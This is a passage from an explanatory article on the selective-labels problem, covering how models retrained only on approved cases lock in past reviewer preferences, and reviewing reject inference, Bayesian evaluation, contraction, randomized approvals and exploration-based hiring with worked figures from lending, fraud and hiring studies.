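or about 16%. Say that exactly two succeed, and that 20 people from B apply in every round. In the first round B's score is 0.40, and the model rejects all 20. The employer retrains, but the records for B are still two successes out of five, so the next 20 get the same answer. After ten rounds the model has turned down 200 people, about 140 of whom would have done well, and the score is still 0.40.

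If three or more of the five succeed, the model approves all 20 people in the first round, and B's score is then based on 25 outcomes. The chance that the score falls below the bar at that point is about 0.9%, and the risk keeps shrinking as outcomes accumulate, so nearly all of the risk comes from the first five outcomes.

If the reviewers had approved 50 people from B, the chance of a score below the bar would have been about 0.09%. That chance would be higher for a group whose true success rate was only just above the bar.

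| Members of B approved in the past | Chance of lock-in, true rate 70% | Chance of lock-in, true rate 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 16.3% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| 50 | 0.09% | 19.7% |

Nobody in this example is prejudiced any more, but the reviewers' old preference still does harm because it left so few outcomes for B that bad luck can determine B's score. Real models are usually less sensitive to a few outcomes, because they pull a small group's score towards the average for similar applicants. That protects B from five unlucky outcomes if the similar applicants are a fair guide to B, but otherwise it biases B's score.

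### Mistaken rejections stay hidden

Another group, C, has a true success rate of only 30%. If the reviewers approved five of its members, there is a 16.3% chance that three or more succeed, the same as the chance of a misleading start for B. If that happens, the model approves 20 people from C in the next round, and about six of them succeed. With these outcomes added, there is a 94% chance that C's score falls below the bar. If it doesn't, the model approves another 20 people from C, which gives the employer 20 more outcomes to learn from.

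Approving the wrong person is a mistake that usually lasts one round, because the approval produces evidence of the error. Rejecting the right person produces no evidence, so the same amount of bad luck leads to a permanent mistake. Theorists call this one-sided feedback or, as *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) notes, "apple tasting", since a taster finds out about an apple only by biting into it.

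*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) argues that a model trained on the outcomes of past approvals collects too few cases in the regions where it wrongly predicts failure, and may never correct itself even if feedback keeps arriving. The paper treats this as a more serious problem than imbalance, which practitioners commonly think is the main one. Imbalance here means that good outcomes are more frequent among the approved than among applicants in general.

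Over many groups and many rounds, retraining tends to remove scores that are too high and keep those that are too low, so the model becomes too strict. One simulation in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* fits this pattern. A model with outcomes only for the people it approved eventually approved 24.2% of applicants, compared with 33.8% for a model with outcomes for everyone. On the cases with outcomes, the first model seemed slightly better at ranking applicants, scoring 0.795 against 0.779 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On all applicants, it scored 0.671 and the other model scored 0.777.

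### When agreement is expertise

In Cowgill's theory, a model learns less from reviewers who decide consistently. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), an earlier paper on the same theory, concludes that experts' decisions may make poor training data because experts vary too little. De-Arteaga and co-authors start from the same gap in the data but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that when every expert rejects a certain kind of case, the most likely reason is often that the case is easy, and that a model that ignores this discards knowledge it can't get from outcomes.

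Their 2018 paper turns this into a procedure. An analyst first fits a model of the human decisions, which is possible because every case has one. The analyst then picks out the cases whose estimated chance of approval is below some small $\varepsilon$, such as 0.05, and adds them to the training data with the human decision standing in for the outcome:

$$S_A = \{(X_i, Y_i) : D_i = 1\} \cup \{(X_i, D_i) : P(D_i = 1 \mid X_i) < \varepsilon\}$$

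The method keeps the real outcomes, where these exist, for cases on which the experts disagreed. It assumes failure only where rejection was almost certain, instead of counting every rejected applicant as a failure.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on calls to the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline. On the real records it made no difference to overall performance, probably because the workers were rarely near certain to dismiss a call. The researchers then altered the records so that only calls with a more than 90% chance of investigation could count as investigated, and all the rest counted as correctly dismissed. On the altered records, the model trained on outcomes alone did poorly, but testing it on the investigated calls didn't reveal this. Because the researchers had defined the dismissals as correct, the result shows how much the method gains when the experts are right,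 but not how often they are right.

The method may also help preserve staff's trust in the model. Staff who see a model contradict them on cases they find obvious may stop trusting it, even on the difficult cases where it could help.

In most organisations only one person judges each case, so nobody can observe agreement directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate it with influence functions in their later work, which introduced the mixed label described in the previous section. Influence functions measure how much a model's prediction would change if certain training cases counted for slightly more or less. If the records of many different workers all push the predicted decision for a case the same way, the method treats the workers as consistent. If the prediction depends on one worker's habits, the method keeps the real outcome as the label.

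De-Arteaga and colleagues call past expert decisions a rich but imperfect source of information. The imperfection matters most when the experts share a prejudice. If every expert screened out all women, the method would treat them as consistent and train the model to screen out women too.

### Why the records can't settle it

If ten reviewers have between them rejected all 200 applicants with a certain kind of file, the employer's records contain 200 rejections and no outcomes. The records would be the same whether only 10% of those applicants would have succeeded and the reviewers knew what they were doing, or 70% would have succeeded and the reviewers had all picked up the same prejudice.

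In general, if $D=0$ for everyone with features $x$, the records are equally likely under any value of $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ from 0 to 1. No statistical method can distinguish between these values without an added assumption. A larger sample doesn't help, since even 20,000 rejections would fit every value equally well. Counting the reviewers who agree doesn't help much either. Ten who reached the same view separately would be stronger evidence than one, but ten who learned the job from the same manager may not be.

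The two lines of work therefore make different assumptions about the same gap in the data. De-Arteaga and co-authors assume that decisions experts agree on are usually correct, which they consider reasonable when the experts are knowledgeable. Cowgill assumes that the recruiter's bias doesn't fade with experience. Which assumption fits a given employer depends on facts that its records don't contain.

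Sometimes those facts are easy to find. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova mention that defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail if the charge is murder. Judges who all detain such defendants are following a rule, so their agreement isn't evidence of either insight or prejudice. In other cases, reviewers can give a reason that someone can check, such as a licence the job requires. Another employer may have hired similar people and know how they did. If none of these is available, the organisation can approve a few rejected applicants at random and see how they do.

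### What to count before retraining

The easiest check is a table of past approvals by group and by region of the feature space (a set of applicants with broadly similar files). It should list how many people applied, how many the reviewers approved, and how many approved applicants already have a known outcome, since label delay can leave recent approvals without one. The counts matter more than the rates, because a 2% approval rate among 10,000 applicants gives 200 outcomes, while a 50% rate among eight applicants gives only four.

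A group's total can hide subgroups with few approvals. Fifty approvals from group B would look safe from lock-in at a true success rate of 70%. But if 48 of them went to graduates of two well-known universities, the model's estimates for all other applicants from B are based on two people. When there are too many features to tabulate by hand, a model of past approvals, like the one in De-Arteaga and co-authors' procedure, can find these subgroups. The organisation can then repeat the lock-in calculation for each subgroup, using its own approval bar and a success rate slightly above that bar.

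The other check is whether reviewers agree about the same case. The organisation samples old files, including rejected ones, and gives each file to at least two reviewers who work separately. It first removes the original decision, and also any model score, because reviewers tend to defer to scores. Cowgill recommends such "noise audits", an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, partly because an organisation can run one before it builds anything.

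Raw agreement is hard to interpret when approvals are rare. If two reviewers each approve a random 5% of files, they will agree on 90.5% of them by luck, since $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. A standard remedy is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of about 0.05, which is close to none. The calculation should be separate for each group, because reviewers may be erratic about A and unanimous about B.

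Old records can partly replace the audit if the organisation assigned files to reviewers at random. If one reviewer then approved 10% of B's applicants and another approved 30%, the difference comes from the reviewers, not the applicants. The lenient reviewer's extra approvals are close to the accidental experiment in Cowgill's theory. Without random assignment, the lenient reviewer may have received better files.

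Retraining on outcomes has the best chance of correcting an old preference in regions with many approvals and frequent disagreement between reviewers. If a region has many approvals but reviewers agree closely on which applicants deserve them, they may be using something that the file doesn't record, and the model's scores for that region are probably too high. If a region has almost no approvals and reviewers agree on nearly every rejection, retraining on the same records will repeat their judgment, right or wrong, so the organisation has to get new outcomes or decide openly to trust the reviewers.

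## Estimating and testing without outcomes for the rejected

To find out how rejected applicants would have performed, a lender has to lend to people it expects to default. Many lenders first try the cheaper method of estimating the missing outcomes from records they already have, which is called reject inference. Similar estimates can help a lender test a model, though researchers have studied this use much less. How well either use works depends on why the outcomes are missing.

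### Missing at random or not

If every applicant had the same chance of approval, as in a lottery, statisticians would call the rejected applicants' outcomes missing completely at random. Lenders don't work like that. Outcomes are missing at random if the chance of approval depends on the recorded features $X$ but, among applicants with the same features, has nothing to do with whether they would repay:

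$$P(D=1 \mid X, Y) = P(D=1 \mid X)$$

If this equation fails, the outcomes are missing not at random.

The names are confusing. When a lender's model makes every decision, nothing is left to chance, but the missing outcomes are still technically "missing at random" because the model's score depends only on $X$. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) adds that this remains true when a lender changes its model, as long as it has documented the changes and knows exactly how it made each decision.

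The equation often fails when loan officers override the model. Suppose the model recommends approving all 100 applicants from the first section, whose files are identical, but the loan officer again approves only 50 after interviewing them. The officer approves 47 of the 80 who would repay (59%) and three of the 20 who would default (15%). Since the files are the same, the difference in approval rates comes from the interviews.

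Outcomes are still missing at random after an override if the reason for it is in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues mention that staff may reject applicants with a County Court Judgment, an English court order to pay a debt, despite a good score. This does not matter if the lender records these judgments as a feature. But outcomes stop being missing at random when a lender loses a feature that influenced its past approvals, for example because of a new privacy law. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, note that many researchers trace the need for reject inference to such a missing variable.

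A lender usually can't tell which case it is in. The equation compares applicants who would repay with applicants who would default, and the lender doesn't know which of the people it rejected would have repaid.

Even if outcomes are missing at random, positivity can fail, meaning that some kinds of applicant had no chance of approval. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lending company. About 46% of the applicants had a credit score below 660, and none of that group got a loan.

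### How lenders fill in the gaps

Most reject inference methods are empirical, as Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring*, and their assumptions often go unstated.

The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a default. This is the third label from the section on choosing what to predict, and it is correct only if all of them would have defaulted.

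With a hard cut-off, the lender fits a model on approved applicants and uses it to score the rejected ones. The lender labels rejected applicants as defaults if their predicted risk is above some threshold and as repayments otherwise, then fits a new model on everyone. The method requires outcomes to be missing at random and the first model to be accurate for kinds of applicant absent from its training data. It also replaces probabilities with definite labels. If 100 rejected applicants each have a predicted default risk of 40% and the threshold is 50%, they all go into the training data as good payers, although the predictions imply 40 expected defaults.

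Parcelling avoids this by sorting the rejected applicants into bands by score and labelling a random share of each band as defaults. In the 40% band, that would be 40 of the 100. An analyst who thinks the reviewers had good reasons for rejecting these people can raise the number to, say, 50. Parcelling can work even when outcomes are missing not at random, but only if the analyst chooses the right increase, which they can't work out from the lender's records.

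Reweighting, which includes the inverse probability weighting from the previous section, counts approved applicants several times to stand in for similar rejected ones, without adding any labels. It requires positivity and outcomes that are missing at random.

The simpler reject inference methods are most defensible when these assumptions hold, but a lender may not need them then. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that if outcomes are missing at random, a model such as logistic regression needs no correction for bias. It estimates the chance of repayment for given features, which in this case is the same among the approved as among everyone else. The model's formula also has to fit the rejected applicants.

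Heckman-type models, named after the economist James Heckman, are meant for outcomes missing not at random. They describe approval and repayment with one equation each:

$$D = 1 \text{ if } X\gamma + u > 0, \qquad Y = 1 \text{ if } X\beta + \varepsilon > 0$$

Here $u$ is everything outside the file that affected the approval, and $\varepsilon$ is everything outside the file that affects repayment. If the reviewer's extra information was useful, the two are positively correlated. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution and estimates their correlation $\rho$ along with the other parameters. If both have a variance of 1, then among approved applicants

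$$E[\varepsilon \mid X, D=1] = \rho \, \frac{\phi(X\gamma)}{\Phi(X\gamma)}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(X\gamma)$ is the applicant's chance of approval. The fraction is about 0.2 for someone who had a 90% chance of approval and about 1.8 for someone who had a 10% chance. In other words, a person who got a loan despite a weak file probably had something else in their favour, so their repayment is weaker evidence about other people with weak files.

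Bias-aware self-learning, the method that Kozodoi and colleagues propose, labels only some of the rejected applicants:

1. An algorithm trained on the approved applicants measures how similar each rejected applicant is to them. The lender drops the least similar, because the model's predictions for them are unreliable, and the most similar, because they add little information.
2. A simple logistic regression, fitted on the approved, scores a random sample of those who remain.
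3. The lender labels only the extremes. Applicants with the lowest predicted risk count as repayments and those with the highest as defaults. It adds more defaults than repayments, since rejected applicants are more likely to default.
4. It adds these cases to the training data and fits a stronger model, which will make the real decisions.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no confident cases are left, the stronger model stops improving, or it reaches a set number of repetitions.

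The method depends on the logistic regression being accurate for people who are fairly similar to the approved applicants, and it makes no predictions for anyone else.

### Reject inference for a group that deserved approval

The simpler methods are unlikely to correct the score of a group that the model underrates. In the previous section, group B had a true success rate of 70%, but only two of its five approved members had succeeded. Its score was therefore 0.40, below the employer's bar of 0.50, so the employer rejected the next 20 applicants from B. Suppose the employer now uses reject inference before it retrains.

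| Method | Labels for the 20 rejected | B's new score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count all as failures | 0 successes | 0.08 |
| Hard cut-off at 0.50 | 0 successes | 0.08 |
| Parcelling, same rate as the approved | 8 successes | 0.40 |
| Parcelling, failure rate raised by a quarter | 5 successes | 0.28 |
| Reweighting | None, but each of the five counts five times | 0.40 |
| True outcomes, on average | 14 successes | 0.64 |

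Only the true outcomes would raise B's score above the threshold. The methods derive their labels from the wrong score or from the assumption that rejected applicants are worse. Parcelling at the same rate seems harmless, but it makes B's score of 0.40 appear to rest on 25 records instead of five, so real outcomes that arrive later will shift it less. Bias-aware self-learning would probably leave B out, because a score of 0.40 isn't extreme enough for a confident label.

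A real model can also learn about B from other applicants with similar files, and reject inference might improve that part of its estimate. But an organisation shouldn't expect reject inference alone to undo an old preference.

### A test with randomly approved loans

Most studies of reject inference test their methods on approved applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data contain 39,579 approved applications, 18,047 rejected ones, and 1,967 that Monedo approved at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Each application has 2,409 features. A loan counts as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

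Among the normally approved loans, 39% were bad, compared with 66% in the random sample. Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants, and at those rates the two figures imply that 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted. So it was right about most of them, but 16% to 27% would have repaid.

The researchers applied each method to the training data, fitted a model, and tested it on the random sample. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen good payer above a randomly chosen bad one. They also measured the share of bad loans among those the model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

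| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the rejected | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count all rejected as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman-type model (two-step) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
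| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling all rejected applicants as bad gave the worst results, even though the label would have been right for around three quarters of them or more. Most of the other methods barely changed the result. Bias-aware self-learning did best on every measure, and using it instead of a model that ignores rejected applicants would mean about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000. The largest part of its gain came from the filtering in step 1, which suggests that choosing whom to leave unlabelled matters more than how the lender labels the rest.

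This is good evidence because the test sample included people the lender would normally reject. But it comes from one lender with unusually risky customers, and the researchers were testing their own method.

They also simulated a lender that retrained its model on its approved applicants over 500 rounds, and compared this model with one that learned from everyone's outcomes. The lender's model improved as its data grew, but it never caught up, and its bad rate was six percentage points higher on average. Bias-aware self-learning recovered about a quarter of the difference. It helped when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants, in a population where 30% were good payers.

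To study overrides, Kozodoi and colleagues gave applicants a third feature that was hidden from the model, and replaced some of the approved applicants based on its value. The Heckman-type model did very badly when there were few overrides. When an accurate model makes nearly all the decisions, approval and repayment depend on almost the same things, so the method can't easily separate them. It outperformed bias-aware self-learning only when overrides affected more than about 20% of applications. The researchers consider a rate that high implausible for a lender that relies on automated decisions, but realistic for some banks.

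### Why overrides are hard to correct for

Another way to handle outcomes missing not at random is to use a shadow variable, a feature that predicts repayment but has no influence of its own on approval. Suppose that approved applicants who repaid had lived at their address for six years on average, and those who defaulted for two. If the lender never considered time at address, rejected applicants who would have repaid should also average six years, and those who would have defaulted two. So if rejected applicants average three years overall, about a quarter of them would have repaid.

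If the averages were 6.0 and 5.9 years instead, the calculation would be useless, because a tiny error in either would change the answer completely. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) finds this problem in an earlier study, co-authored by Bücker, of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. The study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because the bank's decisions seemed to ignore it, but this variable hardly predicted repayment either. Its test statistic was 0.33, against a usual standard of 10. After weighting, the accepted applications carried about as much information as 154 equally weighted ones.

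None of the bank's other 12 features would have been a good replacement. Only the credit bureau score met the standard, but it strongly influenced the bank's decisions. Bücker then checked 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014 and found no usable feature there either. This is because a lender that wants to avoid defaults will use any feature that predicts them, and a feature it uses can't be a shadow variable.

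Other recent work on reject inference is mixed. A conference abstract, *Reject Inference* (2025), describes a continuing dispute in which some researchers attribute any benefit to chance and others expect moderate improvements. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, also label only rejected applicants close to the approved population. A later version, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between AUC and a measure designed for reject inference. The method consistently beat earlier ones on the reject-inference measure, which Ribeiro and Raimundo prefer, but was only competitive on AUC. Bücker also cites a 2026 study by Bruno Scarone and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, which found that over repeated retraining, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of positive cases the model identifies, collapses.

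### Testing on approved applicants misleads

Testing a model on approved applicants can greatly underestimate its bad rate. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test put the rate at 1.4%, while the true rate on a sample of all applicants was about 21%.

Testing a new model only on applicants the old model approved gives results that are too optimistic, because the old model has already removed most of the applicants it could flag as risky. In use, the new model has to select from all applicants. Some of those it wrongly rates as safe are people the old model would have rejected, and the test data contain none of them.

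Testing on approved applicants can inflate some models' results more than others, so a lender may pick the wrong model. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained a set of models with different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on approved applicants and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing the top model on approved applicants was hardly better than choosing at random.

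The results can also improve misleadingly from round to round. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that retrains on the customers it approves, using three sets of loans with known outcomes. Over time, recall and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) rose, while accuracy fell slightly. The researchers call the improvement an illusion because the bank's data were becoming less representative.

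Running the model on rejected applicants doesn't show whether its ratings are accurate unless there are outcomes to compare them with. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small businesses in Malaysia, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones, and it rated 256 of them high risk. This shows that the model's ratings mostly match the earlier rejections, which could also happen if both were wrong.

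### Bayesian evaluation

Kozodoi and colleagues propose a way to include rejected applicants in the test. It works as follows:

1. The lender assembles a test set of approved applicants with known outcomes and rejected applicants without them, in the same proportions as among all applicants.
2. It gives each rejected applicant a prior, which is an estimated probability of default. This can be the score from the model that rejected them.
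3. It draws an outcome at random for each of them, using these probabilities.
4. It calculates the new model's AUC, bad rate or any other measure on the whole set.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 and averages the results until the average settles down.

Suppose the new model would approve 100 people in the test set. The lender had approved 80 of them, and eight of those defaulted. It had rejected the other 20, and each has a prior default probability of 30%. A test on the 80 alone gives a bad rate of 10%. Bayesian evaluation adds six expected defaults among the 20 and gives a bad rate of 14%.

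On Monedo's data, the researchers compared each method's estimates with the model's actual performance on the randomly approved loans. Testing on approved applicants alone gave a typical error of 0.123 in the AUC, and Bayesian evaluation reduced it to 0.011. For the bad rate, the error fell from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Reweighting the approved applicants didn't reduce the AUC error, which was 0.128. In the simulation, Bayesian evaluation helped less, removing only about half of the error in the bad rate.

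The result of Bayesian evaluation depends on the prior. Suppose the 20 rejected people in the example belong to a group that the old model underrated, so their prior default probabilities are 60% although their true default rate is 30%. The evaluation then estimates 12 defaults among them and a bad rate of 20% for the new model, when it is actually 14%. A rival model that rejects the whole group avoids this overestimate, so the test would favour the model that repeats the old one's mistake. The lender could then entrench a preference while believing that it had corrected for bias.

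Kozodoi and colleagues tested the effect of bad priors by flipping some of the labels at random and shifting the probabilities up or down. Bayesian evaluation still beat testing on approved applicants alone. It also did so when some approvals depended on the hidden feature, although its estimates became less accurate. But random flips and general shifts are different from an error about one particular group, which is the kind that matters most when old decisions reflect a preference. A lender that suspects such an error can repeat the test with lower priors for the group. If a different model then scores best, the lender can't determine from its records which one to use.

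The researchers conclude that better testing is worth more than reject inference. They estimated the profit on loans averaging $375, assuming that the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. Bias-aware self-learning added $2.97 per loan, while using Bayesian evaluation to choose the approval rate added $29.27. The second figure is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 on a $375 loan. The loan sizes and interest rates also come from American statistics, not from Monedo. Even at $21, better testing adds much more profit than reject inference, at least for a lender that can change how many people it approves. Lending to too many people because a test overstated the model's performance is costly, and ranking applicants slightly better does little to offset the loss.

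### Learning from the most lenient reviewer

If several people review applications, differences between them can replace some of the guesswork. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction. It works only if the organisation assigns cases to reviewers at random and some reviewers approve a larger share than others.

Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 randomly assigned applications. The lenient officer approves 80, and 16 of these borrowers default. The strict officer approves 60, and 9 default. The lender wants to know whether a model that also approves 60 out of 100 would do better than the strict officer.

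The lender starts with the lenient officer's 80 loans because it knows how they turned out. The model ranks these borrowers by risk, and the lender removes the 20 ranked riskiest. If 10 of those 20 defaulted, the remaining 60 include six defaults, compared with the strict officer's nine. With so few loans, a difference of three could be due to chance, but the calculation is the same for thousands of loans.

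Contraction doesn't require outcomes to be missing at random. The officers can use whatever they notice in an interview, because random assignment makes their two sets of applications comparable in both recorded and unrecorded qualities. The lender also doesn't need a prior for the rejected applicants.

The estimate depends on the model also rejecting the 20 applicants the lenient officer rejected. Suppose five of them were actually in the model's top 60. The lender would have counted five other borrowers in their place. If one of those borrowers had defaulted, the model's real total would be five defaults plus any among the five rejected applicants. That total could be anywhere from five to ten, so the model might be worse than the strict officer.

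Contraction also can't test a model that would approve a larger share of people than the most lenient reviewer did, which is 80% in the example. So contraction works best for an organisation that wants to be stricter or to choose better within its current range. Correcting an old preference often means approving people whom even the most lenient reviewer turned down, and their outcomes are still missing.

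### Inferred and true labels for blocked payments

In payment fraud, too, inferred labels can be compared with true ones. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system tested on payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Once a week, another language model looks for rules that would improve borderline decisions by blocking certain level 3 payments or releasing certain level 4 payments. A conventional program checks the proposed rules against known outcomes before they take effect.

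Checking a rule for releasing blocked payments requires the fraud rate among them, which can't be observed because they were blocked. The program therefore estimates it from similar payments at level 3, which went through.

The researchers replayed nine weeks of data with 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent. Coinbase had let all of these payments through, and the system blocked some of them only in the replay. The researchers therefore knew the true outcome of every blocked payment and could run the system with either kind of label.

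With inferred labels, it caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a standard model did and blocked 6.08% of payments. With true labels, the advantage was 15.0 points and the system blocked 6.55%. Both versions ended up with the same type of release rule, but the inferred labels made it slightly too broad. These percentages imply that the system released about 76 more payments than it would have with true labels, about 22 of them fraudulent.

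That is a fairly small loss, and it fits the results from lending. Tan and colleagues inferred outcomes only for payments one risk level away from those they could observe, much as bias-aware self-learning avoids applicants who are very different from the approved. They caution that the agreement doesn't reveal the outcome of any individual blocked payment. Their test also leaves out payments that Coinbase's earlier screening had stopped. The company could learn the true labels of those payments only by letting some through.

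## Approving some applicants the model would reject

The payment company Stripe scores card payments for fraud and blocks those with high scores. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how Stripe retrained its model after a year of blocking. The engineers kept the same features, algorithm and amount of data, and changed only the dates the data covered. The new model did much worse than the old one in validation, and it also did worse in use.

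Manapat says that fraudsters do adapt, which is a common explanation for a drop like this, but that adaptation wasn't the reason for such a large one. The old model had blocked the fraud it could recognise all year, and a blocked payment has no outcome, so the new model had little of that fraud to learn from. According to the abstract of Manapat's earlier talk of the same title, a model trained on such data will be biased towards the types of fraud its predecessor missed. The 2018 talk gives no figures and doesn't explain how Stripe ruled out adaptation, but the missing payments alone could make the new model much worse.

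### Letting a known share through

Suppose a site receives 100,000 payments, and its model scores 2,000 of them above the cut-off. If the site blocks all 2,000, the only frauds in its next training set will be those among the other 98,000. Say there are 150 such frauds, all of which the old model rated safe enough to allow.

Stripe's remedy was to let a small share of the high-scoring payments through at random. If the site lets each one through with 5% probability, about 100 of the 2,000 go ahead. The site waits a couple of months for disputes to come in and finds that 70 of the 100 were fraudulent. Each of the 100 represents 20 high-scoring payments, so it gets a weight of 20.

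| Score | Payments | Let through | Frauds observed | Weight | Estimated frauds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the cut-off | 98,000 | 98,000 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Above the cut-off | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 1,400 |

The model's estimated precision, the share of its blocks that would stop real fraud, is 70%. The margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.09$, or 9 points. Its recall, the share of all fraud it catches, is $1{,}400 / 1{,}550$, or about 90%. Recall is less uncertain because it would be 89% at a precision of 61% and 91% at a precision of 79%.

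The weights also matter for training. Without them, only 32% of the 220 frauds in the new data would be high-scoring. Weighting raises that share to 90%, the same as among frauds in the payments that arrived.

This is inverse probability weighting again, but here the site sets the chances itself and doesn't have to estimate them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that payment $i$ goes through, let $D_i = 1$ if it does, and let $Y_i = 1$ if it is fraudulent. Then

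$$E\left[\frac{D_i Y_i}{p_i}\right] = \frac{p_i Y_i}{p_i} = Y_i$$

so the weighted count of frauds is right on average, whatever the model's faults. The random draw also takes no account of anything outside the file, so hidden information can't distort the result as it does when a loan officer picks the exceptions.

The test let through 70 frauds. If each costs the shop $100, that is $7,000, on top of the $15,000 it loses to the 150 frauds below the cut-off. The shop recovers a little of this from the 30 honest customers who completed their purchases. To halve the margin of error, the site would have to let through 400 payments instead of 100, and the frauds among them would cost about $28,000. From the test, the site learns that its model would turn away roughly 600 honest payments in every 100,000, which it couldn't have learned from its ordinary records. Manapat points out that the site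 can then use the same data to test any number of new models or cut-offs, whereas a conventional trial compares only two at a time.

### Testing more where the model is unsure

Approving a flat 5% uses much of the budget on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends lowering the probability of approval as the score rises. The site might approve many payments just above the cut-off but only one in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. It then has to log each payment's score and probability, because the weights differ between payments.

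Very small probabilities make the estimates unstable. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 high-scoring payments are borderline and go through with a probability of 10%, while the other 1,000 have extreme scores and go through with a probability of 0.1%. The site lets through 100 borderline payments, 50 of them fraudulent, and a single extreme one with a weight of 1,000. The estimated precision is 75% if that one payment is fraudulent and 25% if it is honest. When Stripe tracked its model over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped each time a payment with a huge weight entered or left.

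The draws also have to be independent. A fraudster whose payment fails may try again, and over ten attempts with a 5% chance each, the probability that at least one gets through is 40%. A weight of 20 would then be far too high for that fraudster. Manapat solves this by making one draw for the whole checkout session, and a lender could do the same for people who reapply.

### Approving applicants because little is known about them

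Upper-confidence-bound selection takes account of how many similar applicants the organisation has already observed, unlike a flat rate or one based on the score. It scores each applicant at the top of the plausible range for their chance of success, while an ordinary model uses the middle. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the one with fewer similar records gets the higher score.

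This would have freed group B from the lock-in described earlier, where two successes out of five left its score at 0.40, below the bar of 0.50, despite a true rate of 70%. A simple upper bound adds 1.96 standard errors to the score:

$$0.40 + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{5}} \approx 0.83$$

The employer therefore approves the next 20 applicants from B. About 14 of them succeed, and B's score rises to about 16 out of 25, or 0.64, which is above the bar without any bonus.

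Suppose one of the first five people from group C, whose true rate was 30%, succeeded. The group's score is 0.20 and its upper bound is 0.55, so the employer approves 20 people from C as well, and about six succeed. The score rises to 0.28, but the upper bound falls to 0.46, so the approvals stop. Most of the method's mistakes are approvals, and their outcomes provide the evidence to correct them.

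Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tried this on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Approval means a first interview, and the outcome is whether an interviewed applicant received and accepted an offer. The company's recruiters had rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

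The researchers compared two models. Both began with the same logistic regression, fitted to the people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then went through the applications from January 2018 to April 2019 in rounds of 100. After each round, the researchers added the outcomes of the applicants a model had selected to its training data and fitted it again. The ordinary model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model used the score

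$$s(X) = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'V^{-1}(X-\bar{X})}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average file and $V$ adds up how the files in the training data vary around it. The square root is the exploration bonus. It is large for applicants whose files are unusual, and it shrinks as the model gathers records of similar people. Each model selected as many applicants as the recruiters had.

| Who selects | Hired, if interviewed | Black or Hispanic | Women |
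| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. Their share was a third of that among the ordinary model's picks and nearly twice that among the exploring model's, though the exploring model was not programmed to increase diversity. Exploration seems to produce about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the ordinary model, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in hiring rates between the two over the period.

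### How far to trust the hiring result

The 32% and 27% figures are estimates because the company had never interviewed most of the people the models selected. Li and colleagues handled the missing outcomes in three ways.

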